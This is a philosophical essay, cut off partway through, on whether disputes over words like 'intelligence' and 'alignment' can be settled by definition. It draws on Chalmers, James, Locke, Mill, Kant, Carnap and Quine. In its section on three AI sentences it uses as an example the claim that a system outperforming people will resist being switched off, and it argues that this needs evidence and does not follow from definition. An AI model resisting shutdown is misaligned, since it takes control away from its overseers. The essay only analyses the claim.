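# Verbal and real propositions: whether disputes over words like "intelligence" and "alignment" can be settled by definition

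## What a definitional dispute is

A definitional dispute is a disagreement that exists because people differ over what a word means. Philosophers more often call it a verbal dispute, and contrast it with a factual dispute, in which people mean the same thing by their words but disagree about how the world is. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that two people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but they can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

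Many questions about artificial intelligence could belong with either example. People argue about whether a system is intelligent, whether it is aligned (roughly, whether it pursues what people want it to pursue), and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across many kinds of task, has already arrived. Sooner or later somebody suggests just defining the term, though it is not obvious what that would achieve.

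### Ana, Ben and the squirrel

Ana and Ben agree that a chess program beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else, not even play draughts. Ana calls the program intelligent, and Ben says it isn't. Ana uses the word for anything that solves problems people find very hard, while Ben uses it only for things that can solve many different kinds of problems. Watching another game would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on what the program does.

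The best-known case of this kind comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, the second lecture in *Pragmatism* (1907) by the American philosopher William James. James recalls returning from a walk to find his camping party arguing furiously about an imagined squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to try to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The party was evenly split over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James to give it a majority.

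James told them that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". In one sense, the man does go round the squirrel, because he is north of it, then east, south and west of it, and then north again. In another sense, going round the squirrel means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. The man never does this, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. "Make the distinction, and there is no occasion for any farther dispute," James concluded.

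Most of the party accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they had meant plain English "round". Their complaint has more merit than the story allows, because there may well be a fact about which sense English speakers would give the phrase. But that would be a fact about English, and nobody in the camp doubted where the man or the squirrel was.

James concluded more broadly that a dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference to anyone which view were true. This covers more than verbal disputes like the one about the squirrel. His other example came from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought chemists had wasted years arguing over whether certain unstable substances had a hydrogen atom oscillating inside them or were mixtures of two bodies. Ostwald believed no experiment could distinguish between the two views. He may have been right, but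 those chemists had rival hypotheses and were not using one word in two senses.

A dispute can be pointless without being verbal. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers gives the example of a disagreement over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. It would be hard to care about the answer, but the disagreement isn't about the meaning of "odd". He still thinks "what turns on this?" is a good question to ask people who may be arguing over a word. If the answer is "nothing", that is a reason to suspect the dispute is verbal, but it doesn't prove it.

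### Verbal propositions and verbal disputes

People often confuse the question of whether a proposition is verbal with the question of whether a particular dispute exists only because the people arguing differ over what a word means. A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, and it can be true or false. It is verbal if it tells a competent speaker nothing except what a word means, as "A grandmaster is a chess player" does. John Locke proposed two marks for recognising other verbal propositions.

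A dispute can be verbal even when the proposition in dispute is not. When Ana says "The program is intelligent", her proposition is not verbal, because a stranger who knew what she meant by "intelligent" but had never heard of the program would learn that it can solve very hard problems. Yet her dispute with Ben is entirely verbal. When the proposition is verbal, the dispute usually is too. Someone who denies that grandmasters play chess, for example, has most likely misunderstood a word.

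So nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a dispute over it is verbal. Chalmers illustrates this with James's squirrel. Suppose two people agree that the man goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse. They are still disputing the sentence "the man goes round the squirrel", but their dispute is about zoology. The same can happen with Ana and Ben's sentence. Carla and Dev both use "intelligent" as Ana does, but Dev suspects that a grandmaster hidden in the cabinet is feeding the program its moves. When Carla says that the program is intelligent and Dev says that it is not, they disagree about a fact, and opening the cabinet would settle it.

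Verbal disputes are easier to recognize than to define precisely. Chalmers considers two appealing definitions and finds both too narrow.

On the first of these, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if each party could replace the sentence with one that spells out what they mean by it, and both parties agree on whether each replacement is true. This works for Ana and Ben because they were able to say what they meant, but many people cannot. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, calls the whale a fish but grants that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree on every feature of whales even if neither had a tidy definition of "fish".

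The other definition counts a dispute as verbal if one party uses the sentence to assert one proposition, the other uses it to deny a different proposition, and both agree that the first is true and the second false. This definition has trouble with people who defer to their community's usage. Suppose Ana and Ben each intend "intelligent" to mean whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and English speakers mean one definite thing. Then Ana asserts the proposition that Ben denies, and one of them is wrong. Their dispute still looks verbal, since it would end as soon as they had the facts about English. The campers who meant "round" in its ordinary English sense were in much the same position.

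Chalmers settles on a looser account. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. He concedes that this account depends heavily on the phrase "in virtue of". A critic could say that Ana and Ben differ about the meaning of "intelligent" only because they differ about cases like the chess program, rather than the reverse. Chalmers does not claim to know that the critic is wrong. He falls back on a rougher formula, on which reasonable parties to a verbal dispute would agree on the sentence if they agreed on the meaning of the word. He also has a practical procedure, the elimination test, in which the parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

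The word "wholly" in his account allows for disputes that are only partly verbal. If Ben also expected the program to fail when someone slightly altered the rules of chess, while Ana expected it to adapt, their dispute would come partly from their two senses of "intelligent" and partly from a disagreement they could settle with an afternoon of testing. Real arguments seem more likely to follow this pattern, since people who use a word differently tend to expect different things as well. Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal.

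Agreement can also be merely verbal, which is easier to miss because nobody is arguing. Ana and a colleague might both call the program intelligent, she because it wins and he because he believes it could learn any game. They would discover the difference only when one of them relied on it.

A verbal dispute can still be important. Even when everyone agrees about what took place, whether an act counts as "murder" may decide what happens to the person who did it, and whether the public counts an act as "torture" may change how it regards the act. Chalmers therefore reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing people care about depends on the word. If a sponsor had promised a prize for the first intelligent machine, Ana and Ben's dispute would still be verbal, but the program's owner would have good reason to care how it was settled.

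### Using a word and mentioning it

Verbal disputes are hard to notice partly because the people in them do not seem to be talking about words. Logicians distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In "Jim went to Paris" the speaker uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while in "'Jim' has three letters" the speaker mentions the word itself. Herman Cappelen, Ernest Lepore and Matthew McKeever, who give this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), warn that philosophers disagree about exactly how to draw the distinction, and that a speaker can do both at once. If Ben remarks that the program "is intelligent" only in the brochure, he is both using the brochure's words and mentioning them.

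The rough distinction is enough for Ana and Ben's dispute. "The program is intelligent" uses the word "intelligent", so it appears to be about the program. But they actually disagree about the sentence "'Intelligent' applies to things that do one hard thing very well", which mentions the word and does not refer to the program.

A definition mentions a word too. Norman Swartz, in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (1997), takes the strict view that we define the term "pain" and never pain itself. Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), allow that a chemist may discover the definition of gold by studying gold rather than the habits of English speakers. Someone who asks "what is intelligence?" may be hoping for a discovery of that sort. But a person who says "let us define our terms" in the middle of an argument usually wants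 a definition of the word, not a long investigation of the thing it names.

### Four kinds of definition

Definitions of words do several different jobs, and the same form of words, "intelligent means such-and-such", can do any of them.

A stipulative definition declares that a word will have a given sense from now on. Ana might open an article by writing, "Here 'intelligent' will mean 'able to beat a grandmaster at chess'." She isn't claiming that anyone has used the word this way before, so it is no objection that nobody has. Gupta and Mackereth invent the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Their definition makes it certain that raimexes are rational, so nobody needs to find one and check. Stipulating a new sense for an old word is riskier. Swartz observes that authors who announce a narrow sense for a familiar term often slip back into the ordinary one within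 a few pages without noticing.

A reported definition is a claim about how a community already uses a word. Gupta and Mackereth call such definitions descriptive, and dictionary definitions are the most familiar kind. Ben might offer the reported definition "English speakers call a machine intelligent only if it can do many kinds of task." This claim is true or false, and evidence about what English speakers say would count for or against it. Swartz regards dictionary entries as brief hints about standard usage, and he thinks it naive to look to them for answers to serious questions in politics or philosophy.

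Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. An engineer ranking programs might replace "intelligent" with the number of different board games at which a program beats a trained human player. The chess program scores one. This measure keeps some of the everyday idea and drops much of it, which Carnap allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one, fruitful in further theorising and, other things being equal, simple. He accepted less similarity if the new concept met the other requirements better. For example, the everyday concept of fish included whales, but biologists adopted a narrower one that excluded them because it served their research better.

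On this view no explication is the correct one, and two people with different purposes may each be right to choose differently. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that the original problem was often a product of vague language. That reply is easier to accept for some words than for others. For example, a parent who wonders whether a child is intelligent will not be persuaded by a count of board games that the worry was confused.

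An operational definition uses a test or measurement to fix when a word applies, as in "A program is intelligent if it scores above 90 on test T." The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927 by claiming that a concept is simply the set of operations used to measure it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Swartz explains the problem with taking this claim literally. If one laboratory defines "intelligence" as the score on test T and another defines it as the score on test U, they have defined two different things. Neither can say that its test is the better measure of intelligence, because there is no single thing for both tests to measure, and there is nothing puzzling about a program that passes one and fails the other. The laboratories can avoid this problem by treating the scores as evidence of intelligence rather than as the meaning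 of the word, but they then have to say what the scores are evidence for.

These kinds overlap. Swartz quotes a 1973 news report about an Iowa commission that had to decide what the state's law meant by an "objectionable odor". It decided that a smell was objectionable if it lasted more than three hours, occurred more than once in three months, and offended 30% of at least 30 randomly chosen residents. The commissioners were at once laying down a rule, making a vague everyday idea more precise, and specifying a measurement, but they were not reporting how Iowans already used the term. It is a mistake to defend a definition of one kind with reasons that support only another kind, as when someone stipulates a sense of "intelligent" in the first paragraph and by the last treats it as what everybody meant all along.

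### "Let us just define the term"

James and Swartz appear to give opposite advice. James distinguished two senses and the argument stopped. Swartz thinks that students have an almost magical faith in defining their terms, and that doing so usually achieves little. His example is whether a failure to act can be a cause. Students are quick to say that it depends on how one defines "cause". Swartz asks where anyone would find such a definition, and how two philosophers with rival definitions could decide between them except by arguing about cases like failures to act, which is the argument they were trying to avoid. In his view, good definitions come at the end of a long debate.

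The two can be partly reconciled by looking at what the parties agreed on before anyone defined anything. The campers agreed on every movement of the man and the squirrel, so once they settled what the phrase meant, they had nothing left to argue about. Philosophers who argue about causes have no such agreement, because they are still working out what they want to use the concept for and how to treat the hard cases. Ana and Ben are like the campers. Carla and Dev already share a definition, but they still can't tell from it whether there is a grandmaster in the cabinet.

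People arguing about actual AI systems may be mistaken about whether their dispute is verbal or real. So when someone suggests just defining the term, we need to ask what the definition settles and what is left to argue about.

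## Locke's two marks of a merely verbal proposition

In *Of Trifling Propositions*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke offered a way to recognise verbal propositions. He suspected that people use them far more often than they realise, and that noticing this would prevent much useless dispute.

Locke's method rests on his view that a word stands for an idea in the mind of the person using it. Some ideas are simple, like the idea of yellow, while complex ideas combine several simple ones. One person's idea of gold might combine body, yellow colour, weight, fusibility (it melts when heated) and malleability (it can be hammered into shape). That person would define "gold" by listing those qualities.

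### Propositions that teach nothing

Locke begins with identical propositions, which affirm a term of itself, such as "a soul is a soul". Nobody can doubt such propositions or learn anything from them. A very ignorant person could produce a million and be certain of every one without knowing anything about the world. Locke compares this to a monkey shifting an oyster from one hand to the other, which does nothing for its hunger. He adds that someone who has no idea which acts are right can say "right is right" with as much assurance as the best-informed moralist.

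Leibniz replied in *New Essays*, his long commentary on Locke's book, that identical propositions do have uses. A mathematician can prove a claim by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction, and this kind of proof depends on principles as bare as "what is, is". Locke had already granted part of the point, since he allowed that this maxim can show a man that he has contradicted himself in roundabout language. Their positions are fairly close. Leibniz is right that such proofs depend on identical propositions, but a student learns from the steps that lead to the contradiction, which fits Locke's view that instruction comes from finding intermediate ideas and putting them in order.

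Locke never answered the *New Essays*. Bennett, in *Leibniz's New Essays*, explains that Leibniz finished the book at about the time Locke died and left it unpublished, partly because he had hoped for a reply. It was published about half a century after Leibniz died.

Locke next considers propositions that affirm part of the definition of their subject. His first example is "Lead is a metal." Anyone who knows what "lead" means learns nothing from this, because being a metal is part of what they mean by it. Someone who knows the word "metal" but not the word "lead" learns only something about what "lead" means, though more quickly than by being told that lead is heavy, fusible and malleable.

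"All gold is fusible" is just as trifling if the speaker's idea of gold already includes fusibility. Locke thought it would be close to ridiculous to announce gravely that gold is yellow, and he could not see why saying it is fusible was any better. He thought such propositions were useful only for reminding people of their own definitions when they had departed from them.

Leibniz thought verbal propositions had a wider use. He imagined a man in danger who has a bullet mould but no lead, and whose friend reminds him that the silver in his purse can be melted. The man already knew this, but the reminder makes him think of doing it. So a verbal proposition can be well worth saying at the right moment.

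### The two marks

At the end of the chapter Locke gives two marks by which to recognise propositions that are "barely verbal".

The first mark is that the proposition affirms one abstract term of another. An abstract term, such as "frugality" but not "frugal", names a quality apart from the things that have it. Locke's examples include "parsimony is frugality" and "gratitude is justice". He reasons that an abstract idea can be identical only to itself. If "parsimony" and "frugality" stand for the same idea, the sentence means only that the two words share a meaning. If they stand for different ideas, parsimony cannot literally be frugality, and the speaker can only mean that people may or should call parsimony "frugality".

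Locke's list also includes the statement that "this or that action is or is not temperate", which does not seem to fit. A particular action is not an abstract quality, and whether a man's drinking last night was temperate may depend on how much he drank. Two people who agreed on what "temperate" means could still disagree about how many glasses he had.

The second mark is that the predicate states part of the complex idea that the subject term stands for. Locke's examples are "gold is a metal" and "gold is heavy". He includes every proposition that puts a narrower kind under a wider one, such as "every man is an animal".

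### Real knowledge and the two essences

Verbal propositions are certain, but Locke holds that some real propositions are certain too. His example comes from geometry. If a triangle has angles of 50, 60 and 70 degrees and one side is extended beyond the 70-degree corner, the angle this makes outside the triangle is 110 degrees, which is bigger than either of the angles at the opposite corners. This is true of every triangle, because the outside angle always equals the sum of those two angles. But a definition of a triangle as a space enclosed by three lines does not mention outside angles, so a person can know what "triangle" means and still need a proof. Locke therefore calls the proposition that the outside angle is bigger a real truth, although it is as certain as "a triangle has three sides".

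In his other example, "man" stands for anything that has sense, motion, reason and laughter. The claim that opium would put any such thing to sleep goes beyond this definition, so it is more than verbal. Unlike the claim about triangles, it is not certain, because we can't deduce it from those four qualities and have to observe how opium affects people.

Locke explains the difference between these cases by distinguishing two senses of "essence". The nominal essence of a kind of thing is the complex idea that people attach to its name, and a thing must fit that idea to deserve the name. The real essence is the inner constitution that gives the thing its observable qualities. Locke says the two are the same for a triangle, since "a space enclosed by three lines" is both what the word means and the source of all the figure's properties. They differ for the gold ring on his finger. Its colour,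 weight and fusibility entitle it to the name "gold", but those qualities depend on the arrangement of parts too small to see, which Locke thought nobody knew.

This is why a geometer can reason from the definition of a triangle to a new truth about triangles, while a chemist in Locke's day could not do the same for gold. Richard Reilly, in *An Interpretation of John Locke's Classification of Truth*, quotes Locke's explanation that malleability has no connection with gold's other qualities except through the constitution of its "insensible parts". Someone who leaves malleability out of the definition of gold therefore cannot deduce it from yellowness and weight, and someone who includes it can be certain that gold is malleable only because of the definition.

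Locke concludes that general statements about substances, his term for things such as gold, lead, horses and people, are mostly trifling when they are certain and uncertain when they are instructive. He thought observation could make an instructive statement a better guess but could not turn it into knowledge. Chemists have since learned much about the inner structure that Locke thought was hidden, so his pessimism about gold is out of date. His reasoning still applies wherever people can describe what a thing does but don't understand what inside it causes that behavior.

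Locke illustrates the emptiness of certain but trifling reasoning with a man who has a bag of counters. The man calls a counter in one place a pound, one in another place a shilling, and a third a penny. He can then add up a large sum without making a mistake, but he is no richer. He does not need to know how much a shilling is, only that a shilling contains twelve pence and that twenty shillings make a pound.

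According to Locke, someone can define words freely, reason correctly from the definitions, and still learn nothing about the things the words name. He objected to defining the names of substances "at a venture", from one's own fancy or other people's, without examining the things themselves, but he did not object to definition as such. A writer who defines "soul" without such examination can fill a book with undeniable propositions about the soul, each following from the last, and know no more about souls than when he began.

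### Three uses of "verbal"

Locke uses the word "verbal" inconsistently. The chapter *Lockean Propositions* quotes a passage from the *Essay* in which a verbal proposition is one that people put into words, as opposed to a mental proposition, which they form from ideas alone. In that sense, "opium puts people to sleep" is verbal when somebody says it. In the *Essay*'s chapter on trifling propositions, a verbal proposition is one that is only about the meaning of words.

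Locke uses "verbal" in a third sense in his chapter on truth, where he seems to call a truth verbal when its ideas match nothing in nature and real when they match something. "All centaurs are animals" would be verbal in this sense because there are no centaurs. If this distinction is separate from the one between trifling and instructive, truths fall into four classes, and "gold is fusible" could be both trifling and real.

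Earlier scholars accepted that Locke meant two things by "real". A. D. Woozley, for instance, thought that Locke sometimes used "real knowledge" to mean knowledge of what exists and sometimes to mean what really is knowledge. On this view, pure mathematics could be real knowledge even if it doesn't describe the world.

Reilly argues instead that Locke intended only two classes, with every trifling truth verbal and every instructive truth real. He has to show that there are no instructive truths about things like centaurs. "Centaurs have wings" would be instructive if it were true, because Locke's idea of a centaur does not include wings. But only a real constitution could connect wings with a centaur's other qualities, and centaurs do not have one. Reilly also has to show that "gold is fusible" is not real, even though gold exists. He relies on Locke's repeated statements that such propositions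 give us knowledge only of the meaning of words.

Reilly argues that a nominal essence does not determine a real one, in reply to the objection that centaurs, if they existed, would have some inner constitution that might give them wings. Two things can fit the same definition but have different constitutions, and so differ in their other qualities.

Reilly admits that some of the text counts against his reading. In the chapter on truth, Locke seems to treat "All men are animals" as real merely because men exist, although it is trifling by his own account. Reilly suspects that Locke merged two lines of thought that he had begun separately, and this seems likely. But the two marks do not depend on how the puzzle is solved, because they separate trifling propositions from instructive ones whether or not the things in question exist.

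### The physicians and their "liquor"

Locke also considered disputes, and he had once seen his advice settle one. At a meeting he attended, learned physicians had been debating for some time whether any "liquor" passes through the filaments of the nerves. He asked them to agree on what the word meant before they went any further. This surprised them, since each thought he understood it perfectly well. When they compared their ideas, they found that each man used "liquor" for a different one. They hardly disagreed that some fluid and subtle matter passed through the nerves, and differed only over whether to call it liquor, which they decided was not worth arguing about.

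Locke writes that "the main" of the physicians' dispute was about the word and that they differed "very little" otherwise, so by his own account the dispute may have been only partly verbal.

After Locke's time, physiologists found that nerves carry signals electrically, not by passing a fluid along. So the proposition that nearly all the physicians agreed on was real rather than verbal, and it was largely wrong. Defining "liquor" ended their argument but could not have revealed the mistake they shared.

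In Book 3 of the *Essay*, Locke uses the question of whether a bat is a bird to distinguish real inquiries from disputes about words. People who admit that they do not know much about bats or birds can make a real inquiry by examining bats to see whether they have all the qualities that "bird" stands for. But if one person asserts that a bat is a bird and another denies it, Locke thinks the question is "barely about the signification" of one or both words. If they agreed on what both words meant, he argues, they would see at once whether the idea of a bat contained everything in the idea of a bird.

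This overlooks the possibility that two people share a definition of "bird" on which birds lay eggs, but one of them wrongly believes that bats lay eggs. Locke could reply that their ideas of a bat then differ, so they do not agree on the word "bat". But then every false belief about bats would be a difference over the meaning of "bat", and almost all disputes about animals would be disputes about words.

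He recommends five remedies for confusion over words:

1. Use no word without some idea that it stands for. Locke had often heard people use "instinct" and "sympathy" in place of a reason, with no idea behind the word.
2. Make the idea definite. A person who defines justice as treating people according to law needs a clear idea of law as well. Names of substances must also fit things as they are.
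3. Stay as close as possible to common usage, and give notice of any departure from it.
4. Say what you mean by a word when common usage leaves it loose, or when the argument turns on it.
5. Keep to one sense of a word throughout a discussion.

The third remedy is compatible with Locke's view that everyone is free to make words stand for whatever ideas they please. This freedom means only that nobody can dictate what another person has in mind. Locke thought that even the emperor Augustus could not make a new Latin word, because he could not decide what idea a sound would stand for in his subjects' mouths. But the freedom does not entitle speakers to be understood when they use a word in a private sense. Locke calls words "the common measure of commerce and communication" and says that they are nobody's private possession.

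Locke did not expect people to follow these rules when shopping or gossiping, and he thought that anyone who tried to reform a whole language would look ridiculous. He also conceded that there are too few words for all our thoughts, so even careful writers must sometimes use one word in slightly different senses. He thought they should rely on context to make the sense clear, and explain it where context does not.

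### Three sentences about artificial intelligence

Locke's marks are easy to try on sentences that people might use in arguments about AI.

"Intelligence is adaptability" affirms one abstract term of another, so Locke would call it verbal, and he would often be right. Someone who opens a talk with this sentence is probably announcing how they will use "intelligence", and the audience has learned nothing about any machine. But a psychologist might use the same sentence to sum up a finding that the people who are best at solving puzzles are also the best at coping with unfamiliar surroundings. That would be a real proposition, and it could turn out to be false. The psychologist's wording is partly at fault, because the two abstract nouns obscure a claim about people. Still, Locke's mark can't distinguish the two uses, because it depends on the form of the sentence, which is the same in both.

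"A superintelligent system outperforms people" has Locke's second mark if "superintelligent" means, in part, "better than people at intellectual tasks". The sentence is then as certain and as uninformative as "lead is a metal". It gives no reason to think that anyone has built such a system or will. It would be a real proposition if a speaker used "superintelligent" differently, for instance for any system with more than a certain amount of computing power, because it would then be a prediction about what that much computing power can do.

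"A system that outperforms people will resist being switched off" has neither mark. Resisting is not part of what "outperforms" means, so the sentence resembles Locke's claim about opium. It attributes a further quality to things that have a given set of qualities, and it needs evidence or argument.

Reilly's point about centaurs applies here too. Two systems could both outperform people yet work quite differently inside, and one might resist being switched off while the other did not. Anyone defending the sentence has to explain what in the inner workings of such systems, or in the tasks they perform, would lead to resistance. Adding "and resists being switched off" to the definition of a system that outperforms people would make the sentence certain, but only in the way that the man with the counters is certain of his sum.

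Arguments often combine verbal and real propositions. For example, "a superintelligent system outperforms people" and "a system that outperforms people will resist being switched off" together imply that a superintelligent system will resist being switched off. The first premise may be beyond doubt because it is verbal, but that gives no support to the second, and the conclusion can be no more certain than the second premise.

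### Where the marks fail

Locke's second mark depends on whether a quality is part of the idea that a word stands for. Applying it requires the speaker to have a definite idea, and Locke knew that people often do not. He observed that many who talk of wisdom, glory and grace would be at a loss if asked what they meant. The physicians could not have said what "liquor" meant until he made them think about it. If a speaker has never settled whether superintelligence includes outperforming people at every task or only at most of them, there may be no fact about whether "a superintelligent system outperforms people at every task" is verbal as that speaker uses it. Locke would tell the speaker to settle the idea first, which is good advice, but the mark would then apply only to what the speaker says afterwards.

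Even definite ideas differ from one person to the next. Locke describes a child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Other people's ideas of gold also include its weight, its fusibility, or its ability to dissolve in aqua regia, a strong mixture of acids. "All gold is fusible" is verbal for someone whose idea includes fusibility and informative for someone whose idea includes only colour and weight. In the child's sense it is false, since a peacock's feather burns to ash. Locke says nobody has the authority to judge which of these people has the right meaning, since all of them can point to qualities that occur together in nature.

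Locke had seen the problem long before he published the *Essay*. In a 1671 draft that Reilly quotes, he gives the sentence "man is rational" two meanings. If the speaker's idea of man includes the power of reasoning, the proposition is certain but only verbal. The idea might instead consist of seven other things: a human face, two hands with five fingers each, two legs, upright posture, life, and the powers of laughing and speaking. The sentence then expresses a real but uncertain proposition, that wherever these seven occur together, reason occurs too.

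So Locke's marks apply to a sentence as a particular person means it, which limits their use in an argument. For Ana, "whatever solves very hard problems is intelligent" is verbal. Ben, who reserves the word for versatile problem-solvers, thinks it is false, and this doesn't show that he is confused. Locke himself noticed that a man who includes malleability in his idea of gold can draw conclusions that a man with a different idea "can never be forced to admit". Applying the marks can show Ana that her certainty comes from her own definition, but it can't settle whose definition she and Ben should adopt.

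Locke also leaves unclear what it means for one idea to contain another. He says that "a triangle has three sides" only repeats part of the idea, while the truth about the outside angle follows from the idea without being part of it. "A triangle has three angles" is harder to classify. If a triangle is defined as a space enclosed by three lines, the definition does not mention angles, though hardly anyone could picture such a space without them. Locke does not say how to decide whether the three angles are part of the idea or a consequence of it. Immanuel Kant later described his version of the distinction in terms of one concept containing another, so he faced the same difficulty.

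## The analytic and synthetic distinction, from Kant and Mill to Quine

Philosophers after Locke wrote less about trifling propositions and more about analytic ones. An analytic truth is true because of what its words mean, as "no bachelor is married" seems to be. A synthetic truth, such as "no bachelor has walked on Mars", also depends on how things are. Anyone who tries to settle a question by definition is trying to make the answer analytic. But in the mid-twentieth century the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody had managed to explain the distinction. If he was right, it may seem that definitions can't settle anything.

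### Kant on bodies and sums

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called a judgment analytic if the concept of its subject contains its predicate, and synthetic if the predicate adds something. "All bodies are extended" is analytic, because thinking of a body involves thinking of something that takes up space, and denying the judgment would be a contradiction. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic, because a person can think of a body without thinking of its weight.

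In the *Prolegomena* (1783), Kant credited Locke with a hint of this distinction. He was referring to a chapter of the *Essay* in which Locke separates knowing that two ideas are the same from knowing that certain qualities exist together in a thing, rather than to the later chapter on trifling propositions, where a reader might expect to find the hint. Kant thought Locke had been so vague about this that nobody, not even David Hume, had taken the hint.

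Kant also distinguished what people can know without relying on experience, or a priori, from what they can learn only through experience. He held that all analytic judgments are a priori, even those about things we first met through experience. Someone who conceives of gold as a yellow metal needs no experiment to know that gold is yellow. But he thought that some synthetic judgments are a priori too, such as "7 + 5 = 12".

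Kant argued that the concept of the sum of 7 and 5 contains only the thought of uniting the two numbers, not the thought of which number results. To find that out, a person has to go beyond the concept and count, perhaps on their fingers. As he pointed out, larger numbers make this clearer. Someone can understand "the sum of 38,476 and 57,925" without knowing that it is 96,401.

This shows that people can understand a sum without knowing the answer, but not that the answer fails to follow from the meanings of the symbols. Suppose "2" means 1 + 1, "3" means 2 + 1, and so on up to 12. Then 7 + 5 is 7 + (4 + 1), which equals (7 + 4) + 1, and repeating the step gives 12. Besides the definitions, the proof uses only the rule that a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. If that rule is part of what "+" means, the answer follows from the meanings of the symbols.

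The German logician Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, counted a truth as analytic if it could be proved from logical laws and definitions alone, so he held that sums are analytic. Gillian Russell (2014), in *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, lists "5 + 7 = 12" among the usual candidates for analytic truth, although Kant had used the same sum as an example of a synthetic one. Their disagreement looks at least partly verbal, since Kant asked what a person thinks in a concept and Frege asked what a person can prove from it. Frege, however, insisted that he was only stating accurately what Kant had meant.

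### Mill on the meaning of names

John Stuart Mill drew the distinction in terms of names in *A System of Logic* (1843). He called the two kinds of proposition verbal and real (from the Latin for "thing") and noted that they correspond to Kant's analytic and synthetic judgments.

Mill held that a general name denotes the things it applies to and connotes the attributes that a thing must have for the name to apply. "White" denotes snow, paper and sea foam, and connotes whiteness. "Man" denotes every human being, and connotes having a body, animal life, reason and a certain outward shape. A proper name only denotes. Dartmouth stands at the mouth of the river Dart, but Mill pointed out that the town could keep its name if the river changed its course.

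Mill used this account to explain away what medieval logicians had prized as essential propositions. They called "man is rational" essential because they thought reason belonged to the essence of man, so that nothing could be a man without it. Mill agreed that nothing without reason could be a man, but only because speakers would not call it one. Someone who calls a creature a man has already said that it is rational. So the proposition gives no information to people who know the word, and gives others information only about the word.

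"All men are mortal" is a real proposition, because mortality is not among the attributes that "man" connotes. It means that mortality accompanies those attributes wherever they occur together, which only experience could show.

Locke's marks applied to a sentence as a particular person means it, since each person has their own idea of gold. Mill improved on this by attaching a connotation to a name that many people share, so two speakers can both be wrong about the connotation. But Mill knew that many names have no settled connotation, because people learn them by noticing loose resemblances. He also thought it was often too early to settle one. He wrote in his introduction that defining something means selecting which of its properties its name will indicate, and that nobody can do this competently before they know the thing well. He thought chemists could reasonably define chemistry only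 after they had learned a great deal of it.

Mill's view of sums differed from both Kant's and Frege's. He thought that "three is two and one" is a real proposition that we know from experience with things like pebbles, which we can arrange as a group of three or as a pair and a single one.

### Carnap's choice of rules

Few later philosophers accepted Mill's view of arithmetic. If someone put two pebbles with one pebble and counted four, people would suspect a miscount or a trick rather than doubt arithmetic. This was awkward for empiricists, who held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience.

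Empiricists used analyticity to explain why some truths could not have been otherwise and how we can know some truths a priori, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*. If a sentence is true by its meaning alone, it is true however the world turns out, and people who understand it do not need to check the world to know that it is true. According to *The Place of Quine* (2023), Rudolf Carnap extended this explanation to all of mathematics.

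Carnap, unlike Kant, mostly worked with artificial languages rather than the concepts people already have. He gave each language explicit rules, and a sentence was analytic in that language if it followed from them. In his later work, these rules included "meaning postulates", such as "All birds are animals", which restrict how people may interpret the words without describing the actual world.

Carnap therefore held that we choose which sentences are analytic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction* compares his attitude to the way mathematicians treat definitions. One calculus textbook defines continuous functions by one condition and proves that they all meet a second, while another starts from the second and proves the first. Neither author has made a mistake, and it would be odd to ask which condition is really the definition.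 Carnap also accepted that scientists might revise any of their rules, but he would have described such a revision as replacing one language with another.

In a 1955 paper, Carnap proposed a way to find analytic sentences in a natural language such as English. An investigator would describe imaginary cases to a speaker and ask which words apply. If the speaker would call something an animal in every imaginable case in which they would call it a bird, then "all birds are animals" is analytic for that speaker at that time. Carnap also wondered whether an investigator could find out what a robot meant by a word by studying how the robot worked inside.

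### Quine's circle

Quine attacked the distinction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He complained that Kant's definition covers only sentences with a subject and a predicate, and that it leaves "contains" as a metaphor. Quine thought Kant had in mind truth by virtue of meanings and independently of fact. He then tried to work out what this could mean.

Quine started with logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever words we put in place of "man" and "married". His main concern was statements such as "No bachelor is married", which is not a logical truth but becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So to explain why it is analytic, we have to explain what makes two expressions synonymous.

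Quine argues that defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" does not explain why the two expressions are synonymous. Dictionary editors write that definition because they believe that English speakers already use the expressions alike. Carnap's explications rely on synonymy too, because they sharpen a word for some purpose but have to preserve its meaning in the cases where it was already clear.

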